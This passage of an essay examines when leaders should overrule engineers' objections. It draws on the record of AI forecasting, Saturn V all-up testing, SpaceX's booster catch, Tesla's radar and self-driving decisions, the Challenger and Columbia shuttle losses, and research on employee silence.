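Recent AI forecasts have erred in the other direction, mostly underestimating progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to eighteen.

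The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

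Even an aggressive scenario was not far off. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

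This mostly fits the research on planning, though it seems to contradict it. Superforecasters were predicting other people's work, like Buehler's observers, who guessed too late. Company leaders were predicting their own work, and their predictions were somewhat early, as people's predictions about their own work usually are. AI researchers fit less well because many work in the field they were forecasting, though few were estimating a project of their own.

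Todd's scores also come from a single period in which progress sped up, so anyone who expected the older, slower trend to continue got nearly every question wrong, which is closer to one large mistake than to dozens of separate ones. Todd did not score engineers inside the labs on whether they could finish a particular training run by a given date. A lab leader in 2026 has good reason to discount a general claim that AI won't manage something for ten years, but the software record is a better guide when her own team says it can't rebuild the data pipeline in six weeks.

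### Mueller's all-up test

The best-documented case of a leader overruling a feasibility objection and being right is probably NASA's decision on how to test the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that took astronauts to the moon. Wernher von Braun's team at the Marshall center in Huntsville, Alabama, planned to add one working stage at a time, starting with a live first stage and dummy upper stages. In the fall of 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, decided that this would take too long to meet President Kennedy's goal of a landing by the end of the decade. His memo *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963) called for "all-up" testing, in which the first flight would have all three stages live and carry a complete spacecraft.

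Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* reports that von Braun's senior staff reacted with "shock and incredulity". They had fired dozens of test rounds before the V-2 missile was operational, and they remembered many failures with later rockets. They were especially worried about the second stage, which had five engines burning liquid hydrogen. One engineer asked how anybody could put a probability on a first stage working on its first flight. Another later could not recall anyone who had thought the plan would work.

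Mueller argued partly that step-by-step tests would use up expensive rockets to learn about a vehicle NASA never meant to fly. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun admits that the plan to skip them "sounded reckless" but calls the reasoning impeccable. Water ballast takes up much less room than liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with dummy upper stages would be much shorter than the real one and would behave differently in the air. Bilstein adds that workers would have had to rebuild part of the launch site between tests.

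The launch schedule also favored Mueller's plan. Under the old plan, NASA could not fly a rocket with three live stages before the third launch. Mueller's plan would still have a full rocket ready for the third launch even if the first two were completely lost, and NASA would have the data from both failures. The first rocket and spacecraft cost about $180 million, and a bad enough explosion might also have wrecked the launch pad, but no one would be on board.

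Dieter Grau, a Marshall engineer, wrote years later that Mueller could not guarantee success and "the opponents could not guarantee that it would fail". Von Braun gave way within about a week and asked only for a fallback plan. He also told Mueller that his development team was "solidly behind" the idea, which Bilstein calls stretching things a bit. In December Arthur Rudolph, who ran the Saturn V program, was still trying to change minds. He showed Mueller a model of the Saturn V beside one of the much simpler Minuteman missile, which the Air Force had tested all-up, and Mueller replied, "So what?"

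Four years of work on the ground followed. By March 1967 the first rocket had 1,200 open problems, and teams were trying to clear 80 a day. In June workers took the stacked rocket apart because inspectors had found about 80 weld flaws in another second stage of the same type. A countdown rehearsal that should have taken about a week took three. Mueller had won the argument about the order of the tests, but he didn't skip the checks. The first flight, Apollo 4, took off on November 9, 1967, ten months later than his memo had proposed, and worked perfectly.

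The second, Apollo 6, did not. NASA's *55 Years Ago* reports that two minutes after launch on April 4, 1968, the rocket shook lengthwise for about 30 seconds, an effect engineers call pogo. Panels came off the section that would hold the lunar lander. Two of the five second-stage engines then shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart in orbit.

*Chariots for Apollo* explains why the first flight had given so little warning. Apollo 4 had also shaken, but only mildly. It had carried a crude weight in place of the lander, while Apollo 6 shook more because it carried a test article with a real lander's shape and weight. The engine failures came from bellows, the flexible sections in small fuel lines. In ground tests, liquid air on the outside of the bellows had damped their vibration. When engineers ran them in a vacuum, as in space, they shook violently and broke. Apollo 6 supports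 Mueller because it exposed a fault that ground tests had hidden, but it also shows that Apollo 4's perfect flight had proved little.

It isn't clear how badly a crew would have fared. Time's *Setback for Saturn* reported that astronauts would have been "safe enough", and NASA's account describes great discomfort. But George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, told Rudolph that a crew could not tolerate such vibration. The emergency system had also given one of the two signals needed to abort the flight.

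At one point about 1,000 engineers were working on the pogo problem. They put helium into the valves above the engines to absorb surges of liquid oxygen, and they replaced the bellows in the fuel lines. NASA's managers then decided against a third uncrewed test. The next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the moon in December 1968, and the sixth Saturn V launched Apollo 11, which made the first landing. Von Braun had expected the first landing to come on about the seventeenth Saturn V flight. He concluded that NASA could not have landed as early as 1969 without all-up testing.

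Mueller turned out to be right about the rocket, but the engineers' feasibility objection was also about safety. The old schedule put a crew on the seventh Saturn V and Mueller's planning allowed one on the third, so all-up testing also removed most of the flights that would have shown whether the rocket was safe for people. His memo had asked for two *successful* flights first. *Moonport* records that the program's director, Samuel Phillips, called the second flight, Apollo 6, "less than a perfect mission", and NASA tested the repairs only on the ground. In Klesius's *A&S Interview* (2011), Mueller defended the decision to fly a crew next, saying that he had spent about four months looking at every way the flight could fail. Perhaps that was enough, but this decision put three lives at stake, and being right about all-up testing in 1963 did not show that the rocket was ready for a crew.

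### Catching a booster

SpaceX wanted to reuse Super Heavy, the booster about 70 meters tall that launches Starship. The company's smaller Falcon 9 boosters land on legs, but in late 2020 Elon Musk, the chief executive, proposed saving weight by leaving the legs off Super Heavy and catching it between two arms on the launch tower. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*, describes a meeting just after Christmas at which most of the engineers argued against this because the arms were already complicated and a booster that hit the tower could stop launches for a long time. One engineer, Stephen Harlow, kept arguing in favor, so Musk put him in charge.

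SpaceX first practiced the tower catch over water, bringing a booster to a controlled touchdown in the Gulf of Mexico in June 2024. On October 13, 2024, it caught a booster with the actual tower on the first attempt.

The engineers' fears were reasonable. In a recording that Musk posted, apparently by accident, a colleague told him that a wrongly set limit had come within a second of aborting the catch and sending the booster into the ground beside the tower. But SpaceX had designed the trial so that it would lose only hardware and time if the catch failed. It had cleared people from the area. The booster would head for the tower only if booster and tower both passed a series of checks and the flight director sent a command. Otherwise it would come down in the sea. On the next flight, that November, the tower failed a check and the booster came down in the Gulf. If the catches had kept failing,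 SpaceX could have gone back to landing legs.

### Radar and self-driving dates at Tesla

Musk also runs Tesla, which in May 2021 stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America and relied on cameras for its driver-assistance software. The Washington Post reported in March 2023, mostly from interviews with former employees, that Musk had overruled some Tesla engineers who were appalled by the plan. They feared that raindrops or bright sunlight would confuse the cameras, and had asked a trusted former executive how to talk him out of it.

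Tesla had a technical argument for removing radar. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, said in June 2021 that radar sometimes gave false readings, for instance near bridges, and made cars brake unnecessarily. Tesla limited some features on the first cars without radar and later restored them through software updates.

In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden, unexpected braking. The Post's sources also described more crashes and near misses after the change. This evidence doesn't settle who was right, because Tesla was also selling more cars and constantly changing its software, and cars with radar had braked for no reason too. That uncertainty counts against the decision, because Tesla made the change on public roads in a way that left outsiders unable to tell whether it had made the cars more dangerous.

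Tesla's promises of full self-driving are easier to judge. In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In August 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that the self-driving push had caused dissent among the engineers, several of whom had left. In April 2019 Musk promised more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In March 2021 Tesla's director of Autopilot software told California regulators, according to their notes, that one of Musk's claims did not match "engineering reality".

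Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat to watch the car. In January 2026 it started offering some rides there without one. The version sold to private owners still required the driver to pay attention. The doubters were right that Tesla would miss its dates, which it did by five years or more, but any who thought driverless rides were impossible were wrong. A leader who remembers only that the rides proved possible will learn to ignore her engineers' dates, even though those were the useful part of their advice.

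Tesla missed its dates, but in the meantime it sold customers software called "Full Self-Driving" that needed constant supervision. Had it sold nothing, only investors would have suffered. A driver who believes the car can nearly drive itself is likely to watch the road less closely. The objection that the software wouldn't be ready by 2020 was therefore also a warning against selling the unfinished product under the finished product's name. As with Uber's self-driving test cars, other people on the road had not agreed to take part.

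### What separated the good bets from the bad ones

| Push | Who stood to get hurt if it failed | When the result was clear | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-up Saturn V | Nobody on the first two flights | Within hours of a launch | Marshall's fallback plan |
| Booster catch | Nobody, with the area clear | Within minutes | Ditch at sea, or add legs |
| Removing radar | Drivers and others on the road | After months or years, if at all | Refit each car |
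| Self-driving dates | Buyers, and others on the road | Year by year, as dates passed | Refunds and a new name |

In both successes, a failure would have destroyed the organization's own hardware, and everyone would have known immediately. Mueller and Musk didn't have to be right about the probabilities, because their organizations could recover if they were wrong. The first Saturn V flight was very expensive, but it cost less than the series of partial flights it replaced.

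*A Comparison of Software Project Overruns* (Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen, 2005) found that software teams using flexible methods, such as building a product in increments, overran their effort estimates less than teams that worked through a fixed sequence. This was a survey, so the projects may have differed in other ways, but a team that delivers something every few weeks finds out early whether feasibility objections were right.

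The lessons drawn from Mueller and the booster catch may reflect survivorship bias, because leaders who overruled their engineers and went bankrupt are less likely to be written about.

This is correct, so the success stories are almost no evidence of how often such pushes work. But a push can be a good bet even if it usually fails. Suppose 100 companies each push for something their engineers call impossible, and each gains 5 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. If 25 succeed, they gain 125 in total and the other 75 lose 75, so pushing was worthwhile overall. Someone who read only about the 25 would badly overestimate the odds but still be right to try. If each failed company lost 10 instead, the losses would total 750, far more than the gains, but the biographies of the successes would read the same. A reader who wants to copy a famous override should therefore ask what would have happened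 if it had failed. The answer is often in the story, even when the odds can't be learned from it.

Musk's record also counts against the idea that some leaders have a gift for knowing when engineers are wrong. He overruled them about both the tower and the radar, and by all accounts he was equally sure each time.

A firm can get a fairer sample than the biographies offer by recording the leader's forecast and the staff's for every disputed date before work begins. Todd could score the AI forecasts because people had written them down in advance. After a few years, the firm would know how far to trust the leader and the staff. It should be careful what it rewards, since *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the planning fallacy and paying them to finish fast makes it worse.

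## How a safety objection is framed and who has to prove it

Unlike a dispute about a deadline, a safety objection usually has to be answered before anyone can know who is right, so a lot depends on how the objectors present their case and which side has to prove its own. In the best-documented example, a telephone conference on January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of Challenger.

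### The seal and the cold

Thiokol shipped each booster in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure inside pushed the joint slightly open, and the rings had to fill the gap within a fraction of a second or hot gas would escape. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

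In January 1985 a shuttle took off after an exceptionally cold spell, when its rings were at about 53°F (12°C). In two joints hot gas got past the first ring, which engineers call *blow-by*, and turned the grease behind it jet black, but the second ring held. Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson then squeezed a ring between two metal plates and drew the plates slightly apart. According to Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), the ring stayed in contact with the plates at 100°F but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. They also report that the engineers wanted no more launches until somebody had found and fixed the problem. In August 1985 NASA decided to keep flying while Thiokol redesigned the joint.

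### The night of January 27

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) reconstructed the evening before the launch from testimony. That afternoon, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at liftoff. In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's people thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, took this as a recommendation to delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

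A larger conference began at about 8:45, with more than 30 people at three sites. Thiokol's engineers had put together 13 charts in a few hours and faxed them over. Boisjoly explained that cold would slow the rings, perhaps so much that the second ring could no longer seal. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but he knew the cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had blow-by with its rings at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the colder flight had been much worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching until the rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight.

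Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and he thought Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He later agreed that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, though he thought only the people in the room with him had heard it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, at first backed his engineers, then asked for five minutes off the line.

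The private caucus lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly put photographs of the blackened grease in front of them. Both men gave up when they saw nobody was listening. In *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Boisjoly remembers Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote.

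The executives had two technical reasons for launching. In tests, a ring had still sealed after technicians cut away far more rubber than hot gas had ever eroded in flight, and if the first ring failed, they expected the second to hold. The second reason was weak because NASA had officially classed the joint since 1982 as having no backup. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line, said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

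Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning. Hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

### Who had to prove what

Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and his colleagues looked for a way to prove that the motor would not work, couldn't find one, and approved the launch. Lund realized only days later that the burden of proof had reversed, though Boisjoly had noticed it at the time.

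Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail. At the hearings, Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved it, he would have been wrong, because five of them didn't fail. The true claim was that launching in the cold made disaster much more likely. Anyone who insists on proof of failure will reject every claim about increased risk, however strong the evidence.

Some participants deny that the burden of proof moved. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, who thought the conference was very much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. NASA's managers also had reason to question Thiokol's change of position. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*, Reinartz found it strange that the company had been ready to launch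 at about 40°F on the morning of January 27 and twelve hours later wanted 53°F.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, saw the same weakness. He testified that he could understand why NASA objected to 53°F but never why it would accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the booster was qualified for. He argued this with Mulloy and Reinartz while his colleagues in Utah were off the line. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because that much propellant would cool only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero.

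The choice between those two numbers affected which side had to justify its position. The 53°F figure was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA could ask what was wrong with 50°F, and Thiokol had no good answer, because boosters had fired successfully on the ground with their O-rings at 47 to 50°F. The 40°F limit was already a NASA rule, so if Thiokol had based its objection on it, Mulloy would have had to explain why the joint was safe below that temperature.

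A sensible general rule is that objectors carry the burden of proof when a plan stays within conditions the organization has tested, and the plan's backers carry it when the plan goes outside them. Under this rule, one worried engineer can't stop every flight, but inconclusive data are a reason to wait when the forecast is far colder than on any previous flight. The rule works only if someone has written down each part's tested range before the argument starts. Nobody had done this clearly for the joint, so two experienced men could disagree at 11 p.m. about what "40 degrees" referred to.

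### The demand for a number

Boisjoly's failure to quantify his concern hurt him badly, though he did not need a precise figure. The useful question was whether anyone could show that the risk was below the threshold for a shuttle flight, about 0.1% as calculated earlier. Nobody could, because no full joint had ever been fired at anything like the forecast temperature. Boisjoly could also have offered a rough judgment, such as "at least one in fifty", and said plainly that it was a judgment. Engineers are reluctant to do this. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), describes a "trust in numbers" among engineers, who value measurement well above intuition.

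He also told the conference that he had been trying to get more data since October, and he remembers Mason giving him a scolding look for saying so. An organization can overrule almost any objection if it leaves a request for data unanswered and then rejects the objection for lack of data.

### What the earlier flights showed

Some evidence existed, but nobody put it together. Of the 24 earlier flights, seven had come back with damage to the rings in these joints and 17 had not. The charts gave ring temperatures for only two flights, both with ring damage, at 53°F and 75°F. Tufte (1997), in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, quotes an engineer's summary that there had been blow-by "on the hottest motor and on the coldest". Someone looking at those two flights would conclude that temperature didn't matter.

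Adding the other five damaged flights would not have helped much, because the seven were spread over warm and cold days. The pattern shows up only when the undamaged flights are included. The coldest undamaged flight took off at 66°F, according to *Evidence is beautiful if it's artfully displayed* (2002), a newspaper column about Tufte, and all four colder flights had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data.

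Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, did the full analysis in a 1989 paper, using 23 flights from before the accident, and found strong evidence that cold increased ring damage. The University of Waterloo uses the paper to teach students the risk of judging a trend from part of the data. At 31°F, the launch temperature they assumed, the statisticians put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. If losing a shuttle is counted as equal to losing 1,000 successful flights, waiting was worth about 110 successful flights. But 2% is twenty times the 0.1% limit, so these figures also support the engineers' earlier view that the shuttle should not have been flying at all.

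The 13% estimate is much less certain than it looks, because it extends a curve to 22 degrees below the coldest flight. But if the limit for launching is a 0.1% risk, the estimate doesn't need to be precise. Even if it were a hundred times too high, the actual risk would be 0.13%, which is still above the limit.

### Could the engineers have shown it?

Tufte blames the engineers' charts. The charts divided the damage into six categories, used three different names for the same rocket, and listed temperatures for four ground-test motors while leaving out 92% of the temperatures from real flights. He replaced the charts with a single plot of damage against temperature for every flight. If the engineers had drawn this plot, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger" in such cold.

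Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's plot. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much else, and received nothing. The engineers had calculated ring temperatures for only two flights. The plot also mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ a lot. On the cold flight of January 1985, the rings were at 53°F but the air had warmed to 64°F. Tufte's damage score combines blow-by with erosion and heating of the rings, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all.

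Boisjoly was defending himself, but his objection about the temperatures is strong. If that flight is plotted at 64°F instead of 53°F, the steep rise toward the cold in Tufte's plot disappears, because the worst damage is no longer on the coldest flight. The simple count doesn't change, since 64°F is still below 66°F. So even a list of air temperatures, which NASA could presumably have found in its own launch records, would have helped. The commission, as Tufte quotes it, concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the link and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made one, so it seems unfair to blame only the side that wanted to stop.

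Both sides at the conference also treated the leak at 75°F as a point against the engineers, and it did count against the idea that only cold causes leaks. But it also meant that the seal could fail on a warm day, and Thompson's plates had already shown that cold made the problem worse. This was more alarming for the crew than a seal that leaked only in the cold.

No one knows whether a better chart would have stopped the launch, but the executives in the caucus did have photographs of the blackened grease in front of them. *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a post for a University of Wisconsin–Madison visualization course, notes that Tufte's own plot finds a pattern in very little data, and argues that the real problem was a bad decision process that overrode good analysis.

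### Reckless managers or normal procedure

One explanation is that managers knew the danger and took the risk because they were under pressure. The Presidential Commission came close to saying this about Thiokol. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". In an essay that GlobalSpec quotes, Boisjoly blamed "intense customer intimidation".

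Vaughan started out with the same idea. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the commission's report made it look as though "amoral, calculating managers" had acted recklessly. After going through NASA's documents, she decided this was wrong. The actions she had taken for violations followed NASA's rules, and she calls the disaster a mistake rather than misconduct. In her account, engineers and managers had together come to accept O-ring damage over years of earlier flights. Schedule pressure mattered mostly because it shaped what seemed reasonable to everyone, including the engineers.

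The first explanation fits the record poorly where it supposes that managers gambled deliberately. A selfish manager would have waited if he believed the engineers, because a delay would have harmed him little and a lost shuttle could end his career. No witness admitted believing that the joint was likely to fail, although they all had reason not to admit it. Lund testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, which suggests that he took the customer's anger as evidence about the rocket. Boisjoly, though furious, testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, which he had seen happen at many companies. This supports Vaughan, since even the main objector found the form of the decision ordinary.

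Vaughan's account does not easily explain why the burden of proof was reversed. Boisjoly and Lund, who ended up on opposite sides of the decision, both said that the questioning the night before the Challenger launch was the reverse of what they were used to. A manager can follow every written rule and still reverse the standard of proof if no rule covers it. The remedy also depends on whether the manager knew the risk. Punishment might deter a manager who knowingly gambles with a crew's lives, but it does little to deter one who sincerely thinks there is no danger. For that manager, the remedy is a rule that requires him to show why he thinks the launch is safe.

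### A warning too vague to refuse

On the morning of the launch, NASA received a second warning. Ice had covered parts of the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, worried that flying ice might damage the orbiter's heat-protection tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers at the site to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch.

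Rockwell's representatives told NASA's launch meeting that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Arnold Aldrich, the NASA manager in charge of the meeting, took this to mean a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, and noted that Rockwell had not asked him to stop the launch. NASA's director of shuttle engineering said the statement didn't sound like the way Rockwell normally said no. Rockwell's own vice president of engineering admitted that he had never used the words "no-go".

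Ice played no part in the Challenger accident, but the Presidential Commission thought there was so much of it on the launch pad that launching was inadvisable. It found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, and NASA's Aldrich could accept everything Rockwell said and still launch. Thiokol's engineers had at least asked for a definite decision, which NASA had to argue against. The Commission also criticized NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

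A useful objection therefore names the hazard, explains the mechanism, sets out the evidence and its gaps, gives the condition under which the objector would agree, and asks for a specific decision. Thiokol had most of this, and could have had the rest with facts already in somebody's hands that night:

| Part | What Thiokol presented | What it could have presented |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Less chance that the second ring will seal | Hot gas may burn through the booster and kill the crew |
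| Mechanism | Cold rubber moves too slowly to fill the gap | The same |
| Evidence and gaps | Leaks at 53°F and 75°F, and bench tests | Also the undamaged flights, and the lack of any motor firing below 40°F |
| Condition for agreeing | Rings at 53°F or warmer | The same, or a successful firing of a full joint at the forecast temperature |
| Decision asked for | Delay, later withdrawn | Delay, with any disagreement going to Aldrich |

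Six months before the conference, Boisjoly had warned Lund plainly in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order—loss of human life". His main chart for the conference described the hazard as a "higher probability of no secondary seal capability". Everyone on the line presumably knew what that meant, but it was easier to overrule than a warning about deaths.

Engineers who have only a few hours to prepare an objection will often leave something out, and the person hearing it can ask for what is missing. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Petrone that at the launch conferences he was familiar with, the answer had to be go or no-go, not "maybe". Aldrich could have asked Rockwell's managers for a go or no-go at nine in the morning. Mason could have asked Boisjoly what he would need to see before he agreed to fly, instead of asking Lund to put on his management hat.

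## How objections travel upward and where they are lost

NASA received two warnings about the Challenger launch, one about ice on the launch pad and a stronger one from engineers who tried to stop the launch over the seals. Arnold Aldrich, who chaired the meeting that accepted the ice, heard only the first. The NASA managers who had argued with Thiokol the night before thought the seal issue was settled once the company changed its recommendation, so they didn't tell him about it.

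An objection can fail to reach the decision-maker for several reasons. The engineer may never voice it, or each manager who passes it on may soften it a little. It may go to someone with no power over the plan, or a manager whose own deadline depends on the answer may declare it settled.

### Why people keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about raising problems with their bosses. Thirty-four of them (85%) remembered at least one time they felt unable to raise something they thought important. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of being labeled a troublemaker or complainer. Almost as many were afraid of damaging a relationship. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

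Staff may keep quiet even at a firm that never punishes anyone for objecting. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA from outside the agency, seems to have had this in mind in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The panel had seen no evidence of reprisals for raising a safety concern and thought them very unlikely, but it was still watching for leaders who met concerns with disdain or disrespect.

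Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the unspoken rules that people follow when deciding whether to speak up. They started with about 190 interviews at a large technology company. Many employees assumed they should not criticize work their boss might feel attached to, raise a problem without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others. They also assumed that speaking up would hurt their careers. In later surveys of people at many other organizations, those who held these beliefs more strongly reported keeping quiet more often, even after the researchers controlled for personality and conditions at work.

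The unwritten rules against speaking up without solid data or going over a manager's head suit most office disagreements, but they work badly for safety objections. Solid data often don't exist until after the accident, and escalating an objection means going over somebody's head. People also bring these rules with them from earlier jobs, so a new boss who says her door is always open probably hasn't changed anyone's mind. She will hear more if she asks each engineer directly what could go wrong.

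The research is better at explaining why employees stay silent than at measuring how often they do. The 85% includes anyone who had ever kept quiet about something important, so an employee who spoke up 99 times and stayed silent once counts the same as one who never spoke. Many of the concerns were about things like a colleague's competence or an inefficient process, and the researchers could not check whether they were justified. If most of them were mistaken, silence may have done the employers very little harm. In surveys, the people most afraid to speak may also be the least willing to answer. Neither method can detect an objection that nobody thought of because nobody was looking at the hazard.

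### How a warning gets weaker

Even when an engineer speaks up, the managers above her have reasons to make the news sound better. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, surveyed software project managers about the reports they gave their bosses. They estimated that managers slanted 60% of their status reports, and were twice as likely to make a project look better than it was as to make it look worse. Managers slanted reports on risky projects about as often as on safe ones.

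If three managers in a row each slanted 60% of reports, independently of one another, only about 6% would reach the top unaltered. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the 60% comes from managers' own accounts and a manager may follow the slant of the report he receives.

Managers can soften an objection without being dishonest. Suppose the engineer at the bus-battery company puts the chance of a serious fault at 1 in 20. Her manager thinks she worries too much and reports 1 in 40. The director also thinks engineers worry too much and halves the estimate to 1 in 80, and the vice president halves it again for the same reason, to 1 in 160. The chief executive sees a risk of about 0.6%, which is below the 1% threshold, and approves the packs. Any one of these corrections might have been reasonable, but all three managers corrected for the same thing. The chief executive can avoid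 this by asking to see the engineer's own estimate, with any corrections listed next to it.

### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

On January 17, 2003, the day after Columbia's launch, NASA's photo analysts saw on film that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Over the next few days, three requests for pictures began moving up through NASA by different routes.

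Bob Page, the head of the photo group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center. A manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran much of the shuttle program, asked Lambert Austin, a manager at the Johnson Space Center. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team studying the foam strike, e-mailed his own engineering manager, Paul Shack, to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for help from an outside agency.

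The first two requests got as far as the military. On January 22, Hale and Austin each contacted Defense Department staff, but neither had cleared it with Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers in charge of the mission. When Ham found out, she asked other managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and none of them did. She did not ask Rocha's team, which wanted the pictures badly, and she called off the request the same day. A NASA liaison then wrote to the military staff about using the proper channels in future.

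Rocha's request never reached Ham because it went up through the engineering department, which did not run the mission. Shack told him the shuttle program would not be asking for pictures. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling this decision "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but didn't send it. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Not jumping the chain of command is one of the unspoken rules Detert and Edmondson found, and Rocha followed it even though he was confident in his technical judgment and seven lives were at stake.

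The engineers also had trouble establishing a "requirement" because they would have had to show that the damage might be serious, and they needed the pictures to find that out. NASA had not given their team the formal status that its own procedures called for, so they didn't know who could issue a requirement or how. Their analysis relied on a computer model that engineers had checked only against much smaller pieces of debris.

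The engineers presented the analysis on the morning of January 24 and stressed how uncertain it was. Don McCormack, an engineering manager, then summarized it for Ham's team. His summary conveyed the conclusion that the strike did not threaten the flight but left out most of the uncertainty. Years of foam strikes without a disaster had prepared everyone in the room to believe the conclusion.

The request for pictures stopped with Ham, but the reasons for it had stopped a level below her, among the engineering managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the structure of the shuttle program had blocked critical information from moving up. In Ham's defense, the request reached her with no name or argument attached, and any manager would want to know who was asking. Her mistake was to ask only other managers. She told reporters that July that she and her colleagues had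 made their decisions on the best information they had. That is probably true, but they were partly responsible for the quality of that information.

Nobody knows whether the pictures would have been sharp enough to show the hole. If they had been, and NASA had seen them early in the flight, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but conceivable, according to a study NASA made for the board. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, accepted the board's findings and promised to carry out its recommendations.

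### The 737 MAX and the engineers who worked for two masters

On Columbia, an objection had to travel up one organization, but at Boeing, a safety objection to a new airliner also had to reach the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees, called authorized representatives, check parts of a design on its behalf. The people who carried objections to the FAA were therefore supposed to represent the regulator while working for Boeing.

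The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. It acted on the reading from only one of two matching sensors on the plane. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

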